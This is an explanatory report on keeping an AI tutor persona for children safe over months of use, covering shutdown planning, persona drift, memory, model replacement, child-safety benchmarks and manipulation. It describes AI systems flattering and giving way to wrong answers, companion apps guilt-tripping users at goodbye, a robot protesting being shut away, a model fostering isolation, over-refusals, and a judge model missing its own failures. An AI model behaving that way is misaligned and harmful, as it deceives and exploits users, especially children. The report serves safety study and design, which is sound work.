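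Researchers have studied such losses among adults. In February 2023 the maker of Replika removed erotic role-play from its companion app. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that users felt the companion had become someone else, and that many mourned it. The app still ran and the companion kept its name; only its manner had changed. Manner is one of the four parts of Wren's identity, and the one most likely to shift when an operator moves to a new language model. Nora could therefore lose the Wren she knows through an update that the operator records as routine.

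OpenAI's GPT-4o had no invented character, yet some people grieved for it too. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it to paying users within days after protests, and retired it from the app in February 2026. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep it. Some of the people posting had lost a tool they relied on for work, and others had lost a companion. Having no choice made both groups angrier. People who join a campaign are the most upset, so the posts cannot show how a typical user felt.

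Children differ from these adults in ways that could make a loss easier or harder. A nine-year-old may forget a bird like Wren within two weeks. But she can't organise a protest, pay to keep the old version or understand an announcement about servers, and she may decide that Wren left because of something she did.

### What a planned ending requires

Every child eventually stops using a tutor, whether because the company fails, the school changes supplier, a parent cancels, or the child moves on to harder maths. A law can also end the relationship overnight. The GUARD Act, if passed, would freeze companion accounts, which could lock a child out of a program she was attached to. The operator would know the date in advance, so it could prepare her.

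Before discontinuing a tutor, the operator should give parents and schools enough notice to find a replacement. A school term would be reasonable. The child needs less warning, perhaps a week or two, because a long countdown gives a nine-year-old more time to worry and nothing to do about it. Her teacher or parent should hear before she does, so that someone is ready for her questions.

People should write the goodbye, and the tutor should deliver it as written. A language model that improvises might tell Nora that it will miss her. Children respond strongly to that sort of appeal. When Robovie protested that it had been treated unfairly, 88% of the children agreed. They also objected more to the interrupted game than to the closet, which is a reason to let a child finish the topic she is on. Wren's message might read: "Friday is the last day for this program. You can finish your fractions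 before then, and your teacher will have a list of what you've learned. Wren is a drawing with a computer program behind it, so it won't be cold or lonely. Nothing you did made the program end."

The operator would need fixed answers to the questions that usually follow, such as where Wren is going and whether it will remember Nora. The operator might also want to add that Nora can tell someone at home if she feels sad. In New York, an unprompted remark about her feelings could breach the new law, so the operator should put that advice in the letter to her parents instead.

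Nora's record of schoolwork is worth keeping, and her parents or school should get it in a form that a person can read and another tutor can import. The notes about Pickle and Jess have no further use once Wren is gone. The operator should delete them from the chat log, the summaries and the profile, and confirm to her parents that it has done so. It should not send her parents a full transcript as a keepsake if Nora confided things she did not expect them to read. Trained staff may have to keep a few safety records for an investigation. If another company buys the operator, it should not receive what children have confided.

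None of this can happen if the operator runs out of money first. An operator could set aside enough at the start to run the service through the notice period, and a school could make that a condition of buying. Releasing the software, as Embodied did, helps the few families who have the skill to use it. But a Wren that runs on a home computer may no longer have its filters or staff to receive its alerts, so the released version should be plain or speak only scripted lines.

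The operator needs a smaller version of the same plan when it changes the language model. It can keep the old model running until the school holidays, check that the new one keeps Wren's character, and tell children beforehand that Wren may sound a bit different. But if the old model starts giving children dangerous replies, the operator has to switch it off that day. The adults will then have to handle the goodbye, and they will need the letter to have been written in advance.

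## Whether the program's conduct stays safe over months of use

Most changes in a tutor's behaviour are neither scheduled nor announced to parents. Suppose a careful tester spends a day with Wren in September, types every awkward thing a nine-year-old might type, and gets a good answer each time. Nora will keep using Wren until July. By then, some of her conversations will have run much longer than the tester's, the operator's database will hold months of notes about her, and a different language model may be writing the replies.

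Even if nothing changed afterward, a day of testing would prove little, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same message well once and badly the next time. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media published failures it had found in Google's AI search, and that Google said it could not recreate them. Common Sense Media regards the inconsistency itself as the problem and would prefer "some homogeneity" where the stakes are this high.

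### How rare failures add up

Suppose, as an invented figure, that one in 10,000 of Wren's replies is unsafe. That would be a good record for a program that composes its own replies. Nora gets 40 replies a day on 200 days, or 8,000 in a school year. If each reply carries the same risk regardless of earlier replies, her chance of getting at least one unsafe reply that year is 1 − 0.9999^8,000, or about 55%. A class of 30 would get about 24 unsafe replies in total.

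The calculation treats replies as independent, but they aren't if the program drifts. The model generates each reply from a text that includes its earlier ones, so one unsafe reply can make another more likely. If the same number of unsafe replies came in runs of ten, Nora's chance of getting any would fall to about 8%, but if she did get one, she would get ten in a row.

The risk may also be concentrated in particular children. If one child in ten has long, unhappy conversations in which one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, and the other nine get no unsafe replies, the average is still one in 10,000. But that one child can expect about eight unsafe replies and is almost certain to get at least one. An operator that knows only its average failure rate can't tell whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated like this.

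The test also needs to be larger than one day allows. By a common statistical rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*. To support a claim that at most one reply in 10,000 is unsafe, the operator would need about 30,000 replies without a failure, and the rule assumes that the replies are independent.

### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (2025). In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly gives a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it gives an answer that breaks its safeguards. Adam Raine's family describes such a conversation.

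One likely cause is that Wren's instructions make up a smaller share of what the model reads as the afternoon's conversation grows. Li and colleagues, cited by Lu and colleagues in the drift study described below, found that models drift from a persona set in their instructions within a few turns because they pay less attention to those instructions. Wren's rule against keeping secrets is in the same instructions as its cheerful manner, so both could weaken together.

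*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to consider earlier warning signs when it interprets a later request that looks harmless by itself. In the company's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, and a rate of 30% would still be alarming. The company also wrote the tests and chose difficult cases, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

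For children, the decay may look less dramatic. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* had a language model play a child of 7 to 11 who asked five questions in a row. The paper scored each answer from 1 to 5. Many models' scores fell over the conversation, by as much as 0.959 points from the first answer. The decline came mainly from stock refusals and a loss of emotional support, and harmful content did not generally increase. Nora might ask a third question about something that frightened her and be told to talk about something else, and a filter that looks for dangerous words would not flag that reply.

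Telling the models the child's age raised their scores but did not significantly slow the decline. The stronger models stayed fairly steady, so the choice of model matters a lot.

### Persona drift

Over time, the model can stop acting like Wren, losing the chatter and the nest, or it can drift from the Assistant, the developer's character that Wren is built on. A parent would notice the first change quickly, but the second does more damage and could happen while Wren still sounds the same.

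Researchers can look for the second kind inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and many traits correspond to a direction in those numbers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues, including a researcher at Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which locate such directions. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, software starts from a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that do not. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' averages. Anyone with access to the model's activations can measure how far a new reply lies in that direction, or push the model in the opposite direction.

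Chen and colleagues used these vectors to detect changes in a model's character after further training. This could matter for Wren if its operator trained its model on cheerful dialogues and accidentally made it more sycophantic.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the method from single traits to whole characters. The researchers tested three models whose internals are open to inspection: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester or ghost, and also as its ordinary Assistant character. The researchers then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the Assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position on it shows how close the model is to its usual character.

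Next they measured how conversation changes that position. Another language model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Coding and writing conversations kept the models close to the Assistant. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the AI's own nature moved all three models away from it, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

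The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but little of the change since the previous reply. Drift of this kind is therefore more a response to the current subject than an effect of accumulated use. Requests for explanations and other limited tasks kept the models in character, while emotional confessions and requests to write in a particular voice moved them out of it.

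This result supports keeping Wren to a fixed subject. A question about eighths is the sort of limited task that would bring the model back towards the Assistant, while a question about Jess invites the sort of message that would move it away. The persona itself could also move the model in either direction. In Llama, "tutor" was among the five roles nearest the Assistant end of the main dimension along which roles differed, and "ghost" and "bard" were among the five at the other end. A talking bird that teaches fractions could lie anywhere between them, so the operator would have to measure its position.

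Distance from the Assistant is a warning sign, though it doesn't prove that a reply is harmful. When Lu and colleagues assigned a model a role and then asked it a harmful question, its distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The individual cases are more troubling. In one, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience they were afraid to tell anyone else about. The model offered to always listen. When the user decided never to talk to anybody else, it promised to stay "forever" and did not encourage contact with other people. The user had not tried to provoke these responses.

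The same researchers tested a remedy called activation capping, which stops the activations from moving too far from the Assistant. It cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts written to defeat the models' safeguards, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. With the traumatised user, the capped model still offered comfort but gently suggested contact with others. Wren's operator could apply the method if it ran an open model on its own servers. If it rents a model through the internet, it normally cannot see the activations and has to rely on the developer.

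The study shows that drift can happen within 15 turns, but none of its conversations involved a child, a persona set by an operator or a memory of earlier sessions. None of the three models was among the most capable even when the study appeared. How far a current model playing Wren would drift over a school year is still unknown.

### What memory brings back

If Wren started afresh every day, the model would no longer read yesterday's conversation, and some of the drift would probably disappear. Memory brings part of that conversation back. Say Nora tells Wren on Monday that everybody at school hates her, and the software saves this as a note. When she mentions lunch on Tuesday, the software retrieves the note. Wren asks whether things are better, she tells it more, and the software writes a longer note. By Friday, the text the model reads for a fractions lesson could begin with a summary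 of her worst moments.

Two harms might follow. Nora would hear about the subject again each day, including on days when she had forgotten it. The model would also read emotional material before she typed anything, which might move it away from the Assistant persona. Emotional messages from users were among the things that did this to the models in Lu's study. The study did not measure the effect of stored notes, so the second harm is only a reasonable inference, though California's guardrails on memory for older teenagers reflect a similar concern.

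A program that forgets earlier conversations can also miss signs of danger. If a child drops one worrying hint in March and another in April, it will treat each as the first. To address this, OpenAI uses safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. A specially trained model writes them, ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern, and the company keeps them for a limited time. They are separate from the memory that personalises the chatbot. On GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses across separate conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, though the company again did not give the starting rates.

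The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so they contain mistakes even though they are written for this one purpose. They also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so a child who gradually grows lonelier and more attached to the tutor would not trigger one.

Wren's operator could use the same separation. A second program could read the safety log and tell Wren only to take extra care today, or to repeat the advice about talking to an adult. Wren would then behave more cautiously without having details about Jess that it might bring up during a fractions problem.

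### A new model behind the same bird

An operator can replace the language model overnight and keep the name, the drawing and the voice the same. Nora and her parents would have no reason to think that anything important had changed. A newer model is often no safer than the one it replaces, though they might assume it is.

Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports results from KORA, an open-source benchmark (a standard set of tests) covering 25 kinds of risk to children. OpenAI's score rose by nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 both scored lower than GPT-5.2. Google's Gemini 3 models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and xAI's Grok fell by about 11 points over three successive releases. Anthropic's models improved steadily. Companies have since released newer models, but the declines between versions are reason enough to test every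 replacement model.

The instructions can matter as much as the model. Herlin reports that every model did better, by 26 points on average, when testers told it that it was talking to a child of a given age. If an engineer moved Wren to a new model and left out the line about Nora being nine, the upgrade could make Wren less safe.

A replacement can also create one of the situations that models handle worst. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 500 risky messages, three times each. Only three messages caused every model to fail in at least two of the three runs, and one of those was about grief after a model update. Children notice when a familiar character changes, so the new Wren might first have to answer a child who misses the old one.

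### Tests with simulated children

Researchers can't ethically expose real children to a program to see whether it harms them, so most tests use written questions or a language model playing a child. Early tests mainly measured how models answer unsuitable requests. Khoo, Chua and Shong's *MinorBench* (2025) grew out of a middle-school chatbot that pupils sometimes misused. It tests whether models refuse such requests. Results varied widely across six models under different instructions. Safe-Child-LLM (Krishna-Kumar and colleagues) draws 200 prompts from collections designed around adults and separates ages 7 to 12 from 13 to 17. SproutBench also covers emotional dependency and privacy. None of the three follows a child from one session to the next.

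Later work added conversation. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) simulated children in four age bands by varying the vocabulary, length and unpredictability of their messages, then compared the results with recordings of real children's speech. The four models they tested scored above 0.94 out of 1 for educational value but averaged only 0.62 for respecting boundaries, which includes keeping a suitable emotional distance from the child.

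The most realistic test uses finished products rather than the bare model. In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, a simulated child talked to 11 apps through their ordinary screens, with the default settings. KORA ran four conversations on each of 26 risks, or 104 per app. Education apps did better than companions and general assistants. The apps were less safe in conversation than their filters and parental controls suggested, so a school can't judge a tutor by its settings page.

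| Test | The child | Length | Result | Memory and persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murali and colleagues | Simulated, in four age bands from 6 to 17 | 5 turns | Average of 0.715 out of 1 at ages 6 to 8, and 0.797 at 9 to 11 | Neither |
| *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* | Simulated, 7 to 11 | 5 turns | Drops of up to 0.959 points on a scale of 1 to 5 | Neither |
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | Written messages, some from a child's point of view | 1 message | Between 2.3% and 58% of replies failed, depending on the model | Neither |
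| Herlin | Simulated, various ages | Several turns | The average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios | Neither |
| KORA, test of apps | Simulated, 10 to 12 and 13 to 17 | Short conversations | 47% of 1,144 conversations failed | The app's own persona, but no use over weeks |

The rows use different scales and can't be ranked against each other. The failure rates are much higher than a child would see in ordinary lessons, because the researchers chose situations in which models tend to fail. Many of the messages in *CAREBench* come from people trying to harm a child, and the results for those messages have little bearing on Wren. The categories in which the child is the user matter more for a tutor. Claude Fable 5, the best model overall, failed on 17% of the messages about emotional dependency, and GPT-5.5 failed on 44%.

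A useless program can still get a high score. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found that a model that refused every message would pass 99.9% of the time, even though the five-turn test counts a stock refusal as a failure. An operator that trained Wren only to pass *CAREBench* could end up with a tutor that gives a frightened child a stock refusal.

Herlin also found that models that often suggested talking to a parent, teacher or other trusted adult tended to be safer overall. This habit accounted for 77% of the variation in safety scores between models, while avoiding human-like behaviour accounted for about 1%. This seems to support keeping a tutor's character and improving its conduct, although the score covers 25 risks, many of which have nothing to do with a persona, and the models differed in many other ways. The result also doesn't show how removing a tutor's personality would affect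 children's attachment to it.

The largest gap in these tests is that they don't cover long-term use. KORA acknowledges that its short conversations miss "what weeks of use do", such as a bond that builds slowly, and the five-turn test leaves persistent memory to future work. apgard, which builds on KORA's tools, planned to release a benchmark towards the end of 2026 of how models handle signs of risk over time. Until such tests exist and outsiders have checked them, a good score can support a claim about how Wren behaves when a child first uses it, but very little about how it behaves after months of use.

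### A testing regime for Wren

The operator could fill much of this gap itself by having a language model play a child through a whole school year, with Wren's real software writing and retrieving notes between sessions. Some simulated children should do only fractions, since most real ones will. Others should be lonely, have a quarrel that drags on, or mention a parent they are afraid of. The last case is important. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* examined 65 replies to questions in which a relative might be causing the harm. About a quarter sent the child to a parent or family member without qualification, and fewer than a third named an adult who wasn't involved.

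Each simulated child should use three versions of the tutor: a plain one, Wren without memory, and Wren with memory. If conduct gets worse over the year only in the third version, memory is the likely cause. The operator should score every session for harmful replies, unnecessary refusals and excessive closeness. It should then look for a trend in the scores, because a yearly average could hide a few months of worse conduct.

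Replies to the same child aren't independent, so the number of simulated children in a test matters more than the number of replies. Four simulated children would produce 32,000 replies in a year, but that is too few children to support a claim of at most one unsafe reply in 10,000. If the tutor had no serious failures with 300 simulated children over a year, the operator could say with reasonable confidence that no more than about 1% of similar children would experience one in that time. That test would require 2.4 million replies. A small company might begin with fewer children and a single term, and make a more modest claim.

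People still have to read a sample of the simulated conversations. In the five-turn test, human reviewers judged 70% of the simulated child's questions clearly childlike, found minor problems with 26%, and rejected 4%. Over a simulated year, the model playing the child could also drift, until the test no longer showed how the tutor behaves with a child. Automatic judges are limited too. *CAREBench* uses a panel of three models that agrees only moderately with parents, about as well as parents agree with one another. Once real children are using Wren, trained staff should compare some of their conversations with the simulated ones.

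Before changing the model, the instructions or the rules for memory, the operator should run regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The tests should include every conversation that has gone wrong, with names removed. The operator replays the child's messages to the old and new versions several times each, since replies vary, and compares the results. Lu and colleagues used the same kind of replay and found that the fixed messages did not greatly disrupt the conversations, though they will fit the new replies less and less well as a replay gets longer. The operator should not accept a change that worsens results on secrets or self-harm, even if the total score improves.

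At least one company already does part of this. KORA reports that Pebble, which makes a product for children, switched to another model supplier after seeing its results, revised its instructions and ran the benchmark again to check the changes. KORA says connecting its tests to an app takes less than an hour. Lack of time is therefore a poor excuse for skipping the basic version, although simulating a year of use would take far longer.

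The safest memory rule is to let Wren recall only Nora's schoolwork and settings. To test the rule, the operator can have a simulated child confide something in the third session, then check that Wren doesn't bring it up in the fourth session or the fortieth. The operator should also check that the stored summaries and profile don't contain it.

Finally, the operator must be able to return to an earlier version within hours, so it would need to keep the old instructions and model available. If the developer has retired that model, Wren should fall back to a plain tutor with scripted replies. One named person should have the authority to order the change without asking the sales team, and should know in advance what would justify it, such as a single reply that encourages a child to keep abuse secret. The warning can come from people outside the company. From July 2027, Adam's Law, according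 to the text on GovBuddy, requires operators that admit children to have a public channel where anyone can report a child-safety incident.

Restoring the old model doesn't remove the notes the faulty one wrote. If the faulty model spent a week filling Nora's profile with notes about her sadness, the restored Wren would still read them. The operator therefore also needs dated copies of the notes, so that it can remove what the faulty version added and keep the record of her progress in fractions.

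### Companion programs for adults

The findings on drift apply more directly to companions for adults than to Wren, because the simulated users in Lu's study were not children and many wanted to talk about their feelings. A companion also has no fractions lesson to bring the model back towards the Assistant, and its users may exchange far more messages than Wren's. At 200 replies a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would give an adult about seven unsafe replies a year, and a more than 99% chance of at least one if replies were independent.

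Regression tests and the power to return to an earlier version would work the same way for adults. Scores from the children's benchmarks would not apply, because the judges mark down answers that are too frank or too complicated for a child, and an adult may want such answers. The limits on memory would also need to be looser. An adult can reasonably ask a companion to remember a bereavement, but the operator should still test whether conversations become darker when the companion brings it up every evening.

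## Where encouragement becomes manipulation

An operator can only test for conduct that somebody has defined, and manipulation is harder to define than a dangerous answer about self-harm. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) reports that Safe-Child-LLM, a benchmark built from written prompts, has a category called "Hateful or Manipulative Speech" but no published definition of it. A definition matters more for a tutor than for most programs because a tutor's job is to influence the child. A rule against all influence would also forbid teaching, including the encouragement most nine-year-olds need to finish a page of fractions.

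### Three questions

Wren's operator can ask three questions about anything the bird does to motivate Nora.

Influence is open if it would still work on a child who knew exactly what the operator was doing and why. A badge for finishing five sums still appeals to a child after someone explains its purpose, whereas a tutor's "I missed you" works only while the child half believes it.

*Does the encouragement serve the child's learning or the operator's revenue?* It often serves both, since parents renew a subscription to a tutor that works. But an operator that keeps a feature that lengthens sessions without improving learning is clearly putting revenue first.

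*Does it exploit something the child cannot yet resist?* A nine-year-old may believe the tutor has feelings, want badly to keep up with her classmates, or find it hard to stop a game. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship to get them to act in ways that benefit the product rather than themselves.

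A deceptive appeal is manipulation even when the child learns from it. If the tutor Wren looks sad and Nora does five more sums to cheer it up, the display of sadness is still deceptive, even though she practised arithmetic. A company can sell things openly, so a commercial motive is not manipulation by itself, but inspectors can use it to decide where to look for manipulation.

| What Wren does | Open? | What it mainly serves | Weakness it relies on | Verdict |
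|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You kept the eighths as eighths" | Yes | Learning | None | Encouragement |
| "You're a genius" after one sum | No, it is untrue | Her good opinion of Wren | She cannot judge her own level | Manipulation |
| A badge for five finished sums | Yes | Learning, if the sums suit her | Little | Encouragement |
| A 40-day streak that resets to zero | Yes | Daily visits | Fear of losing the number | Usually manipulation |
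| "I missed you" | No | Return visits | Belief that Wren has feelings | Manipulation |
| Drooping wings when she logs out | No | Longer sessions | Guilt and politeness | Manipulation |
| "Most of your class has finished" | Only if true | Either | Wish to fit in | Usually manipulation |

The streak is a hard case because Nora can see the rule and regular practice is good for her. But a streak usually counts the consecutive days on which she opened the app, and after 40 days she may return mainly to protect the number. The operator could instead show her the total number of days she has practised. She would still see her progress, and missing a day because of a cold would not reduce the total.

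A tutor can also mention other children without pressuring Nora. If it says "Lots of people add the bottom numbers at first," she learns that her mistake is common and may feel less ashamed of it. But telling her that the class has finished doesn't help her with the sum.

It also matters whether the child or the AI leads the conversation. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, parents and experts considered a conversation riskier when the AI took it further than the young person had intended, and some saw lines such as "you are just like me" as a hook. If Nora tells her AI tutor, Wren, that she missed it over half-term, "Welcome back" is a polite and honest answer.

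### The Department for Education's list

The English standards devote a part of *Generative AI* to manipulation, and it covers products for teachers as well as those for pupils. The Department expects products to avoid:

- flattery and sycophancy, such as "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!"
- deceiving or misleading the user
- showing absolute or unjustified confidence
- pressure to conform, such as "Your peers have already completed this task"
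- arousing guilt, fear or other negative emotions to motivate the user
- threatening harm, loss, punishment or the withholding of benefits
- inappropriate promises of reward

Products should not exploit users either, for example by prolonging use for engagement or revenue, steering them towards paid options, mixing advertisements into the teaching, or using dark patterns (designs that trick people into doing something they did not intend). California and New York also restrict flattery by law.

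The Department does allow rewards that are transparent, low-stakes and educationally justified, such as a completion badge. The reward must not be tied to real-world benefits, personal worth, social status, academic achievement or anything else outside the learning task. Wren could therefore give Nora a badge for finishing a set of fraction problems, but could not offer her extra playtime, call the badge "Clever Kid" or rank her as the class champion.

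Some of these distinctions are hard to draw. The Department prohibits "manipulative or persuasive strategies", which, taken literally, would stop Wren from giving Nora a good reason to try again. The rule against withholding benefits also seems to conflict with the Department's instruction to hold back a full solution until the child has made a genuine attempt. The two are compatible if the purpose counts, because Wren delays the solution so that Nora can learn by working it out, and Wren can tell her so.

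Rewards raise the same difficulty. "Finish and you'll get a badge" and "no badge unless you finish" describe the same rule, but only the second sounds like a threat. It is also unclear whether a badge for *understanding* fractions counts as a reward tied to academic achievement. If so, the standards would favour a badge that Nora can earn by clicking through the exercise. Emotional cases are easier to judge. Nora may be upset to hear that 5/16 is wrong, but the Department objects to products that provoke guilt or fear to motivate her.

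The Department evidently knows developers need more guidance. It is working with the University of Oxford on an online collection of practical examples, and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined products and conversations. Davies suspects many tools now in schools do not yet meet the new expectations.

### What companion apps do at the goodbye

A character that looks sad at logout resembles companion apps that already respond manipulatively when users say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had a language model play the user on six popular apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye. The researchers classified 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on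 PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none, so companion apps can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulation.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye when instructed, and received one of six replies.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further seconds, on average |
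|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says that it needs the user and exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 |
| Complains that they are leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The most effective reply made them curious. The others worked partly by making people angry, so that they wrote back to protest. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect, though the researchers had doubted that people would feel much guilt after such a short acquaintance. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the program.

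In further experiments, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so a tutor would need neither memory nor a long relationship to use it. People rated the reply as more manipulative than a neutral one, but they were no more likely to say they would quit the app or warn others. An operator that relies on complaints may therefore never learn about its most effective tactic.

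De Freitas and colleagues studied adults, some of whom may have had no strong wish to leave when the experiment told them to. They did not test tutors, and they left adolescents to future research. Children may be easier to keep from leaving, given how many of them took Robovie's side when it protested being put in the closet, but these experiments cannot show how much easier. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) attributes the pressure to a character that acts distressed and makes the user feel responsible for staying. The remedies it reports include natural stopping points, and Wren has one at the end of each set of sums.

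### Children who go along with robots

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested whether robots can exert peer pressure. It used psychologist Solomon Asch's method, in which people do an easy task, matching lines by length, while others in the room sometimes give the wrong answer. According to Gizmodo, 60 adults did the task alone, beside three people, or beside three small humanoid robots. The adults often followed the people but resisted the robots. Children aged seven to nine followed the robots, and when they answered wrongly, their answer matched the robots' 74% of the time.

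Three robots in a room probably exert more pressure than Wren, which is one bird on a tablet. Children also don't copy everything a robot does. In *Who will you imitate?*, a study in a school, most children said they had imitated a robot's odd movements, but video showed they had done so less than they claimed. The researchers suspect the children gave the answer they thought was right. An operator that asks children whether Wren pressures them should expect some to do the same.

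*Persuasion, pride and prejudice* distinguishes going along with others to fit in from going along because they seem to know better. In studies that isolated the two, the wish to fit in influenced people more when the other party was human, while people deferred to apparent knowledge about equally from humans, robots and computers. Nora should usually believe Wren about fractions, but her trust leaves her unprotected when Wren is confidently wrong, which is a good reason for the Department's rule against unjustified confidence.

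A tutor that tells a child what classmates are doing uses the child's wish to fit in, which is strongest when the peers are human. Peers can influence a child without being in the room. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists an experiment in Singapore in which 89 children aged three to six followed the healthier food choices that distant peers endorsed. The influence was good for them, but children of that age are no better at resisting influence when its purpose is good.

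### Tutors that give way

A sycophantic tutor can teach a child something false. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) measures how often this happens. A simulated student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student pushes back in one of three ways. Nora might say that her notes agree with 5/16, beg Wren not to tell her she is wrong, or defend her answer with advanced terms that don't belong in the lesson. The score depends on the tutor's next reply.

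| Student's pressure | GPT-5.2 gives way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Cites notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Pleads not to be wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Uses advanced terms out of place | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Overall, the tutors endorsed or blurred the misconception in 14.1% of 4,529 replies. The true rate may be higher, because human reviewers found sycophancy in ten of 98 replies that two automatic judges had both passed. If that sample is typical, the true rate is more than a fifth. One of the judges, GPT-5.2, flagged none of its own failures. An operator that used Wren's model to check Wren for sycophancy could therefore get a perfect score even if Wren were sycophantic.

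The simulated students followed templates, the test did not measure learning, and both models have since had successors. Some teachers would also object that a soft answer can be good teaching, because a blunt correction may make a child give up. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this and do not penalise tact, so a reply such as "That's a really common way to do it, and it doesn't work, so let's see why" would pass.

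A child may sway an AI tutor just by suggesting an answer, without pleading. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a remark that suggested an answer, such as "Is it…?" Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the suggested answer was wrong and rose by about as much when it was right. A pupil who already understands would therefore get better help than one who doesn't. The effect was largest in the smallest, cheapest models, which a school supplier on a tight budget might well choose. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o. However, these models could answer only with a letter, and a tutor that has to explain its reasoning may be harder to sway.

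Wren's cheerfulness could add to the problem. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports more sycophancy in emotional contexts, and cites work that found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

### How a program can learn this without instructions

A model can learn to flatter children without being told to. After first training a model on text, a developer commonly shows people pairs of replies and asks which they prefer. The developer then trains software to predict those preferences and adjusts the model to produce replies that score well. Suppose people choose the more agreeable reply in 55 of every 100 comparisons. Training will then push the model towards agreement, even though none of those people wanted a tutor that accepts wrong answers.

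Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. Users like this affirmation, so training on their ratings can reinforce it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic (*Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025).

Time spent works in a similar way. Wren's operator might try several farewells on different children and let software keep whichever is followed by the longest use. If children responded as the adults did to Jessie, the software would discard "Goodbye", which was followed by 16 seconds of further use, and keep "one more thing", which was followed by 98. The engineers would see a successful update, and satisfaction scores might not reveal the problem, since the adults in a later experiment enjoyed the prospect of continuing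 about equally after either reply.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that manipulative patterns can also come from training, prompting and personalisation, even when no one designed the system to manipulate. A model that has learned from many stories in which friends beg each other to stay may write the same lines for a bird character whose instructions call it devoted. De Freitas and colleagues do not know which cause produced the farewells they found.

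Calling a product a tutor does not make it safer. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for a Virginia state commission, includes educational tutors and attributes the risks to the underlying technology and to design features such as sycophancy. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) warns that a tool for teenagers can drift into intimacy if its defaults reward frequent use, agreement and attachment. Advertising would make this more likely, because advertisers pay directly for attention. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, argues that OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT introduces the incentives that degraded social media.

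### Measures of success

The operator can avoid much of this by changing what it rewards, in its software and among its staff.

| Tempting measure | What it can reward | Safer measure |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the app | A bird that won't let her go | Gain on a test without the tutor, per hour of use |
| Days in a row | Fear of losing a streak | What she remembers after a holiday |
| Children's ratings | Agreement and flattery | Share of mistakes that Wren corrects when she insists |
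| Messages after a goodbye | "One more thing" | Share of goodbyes after which she leaves at once |

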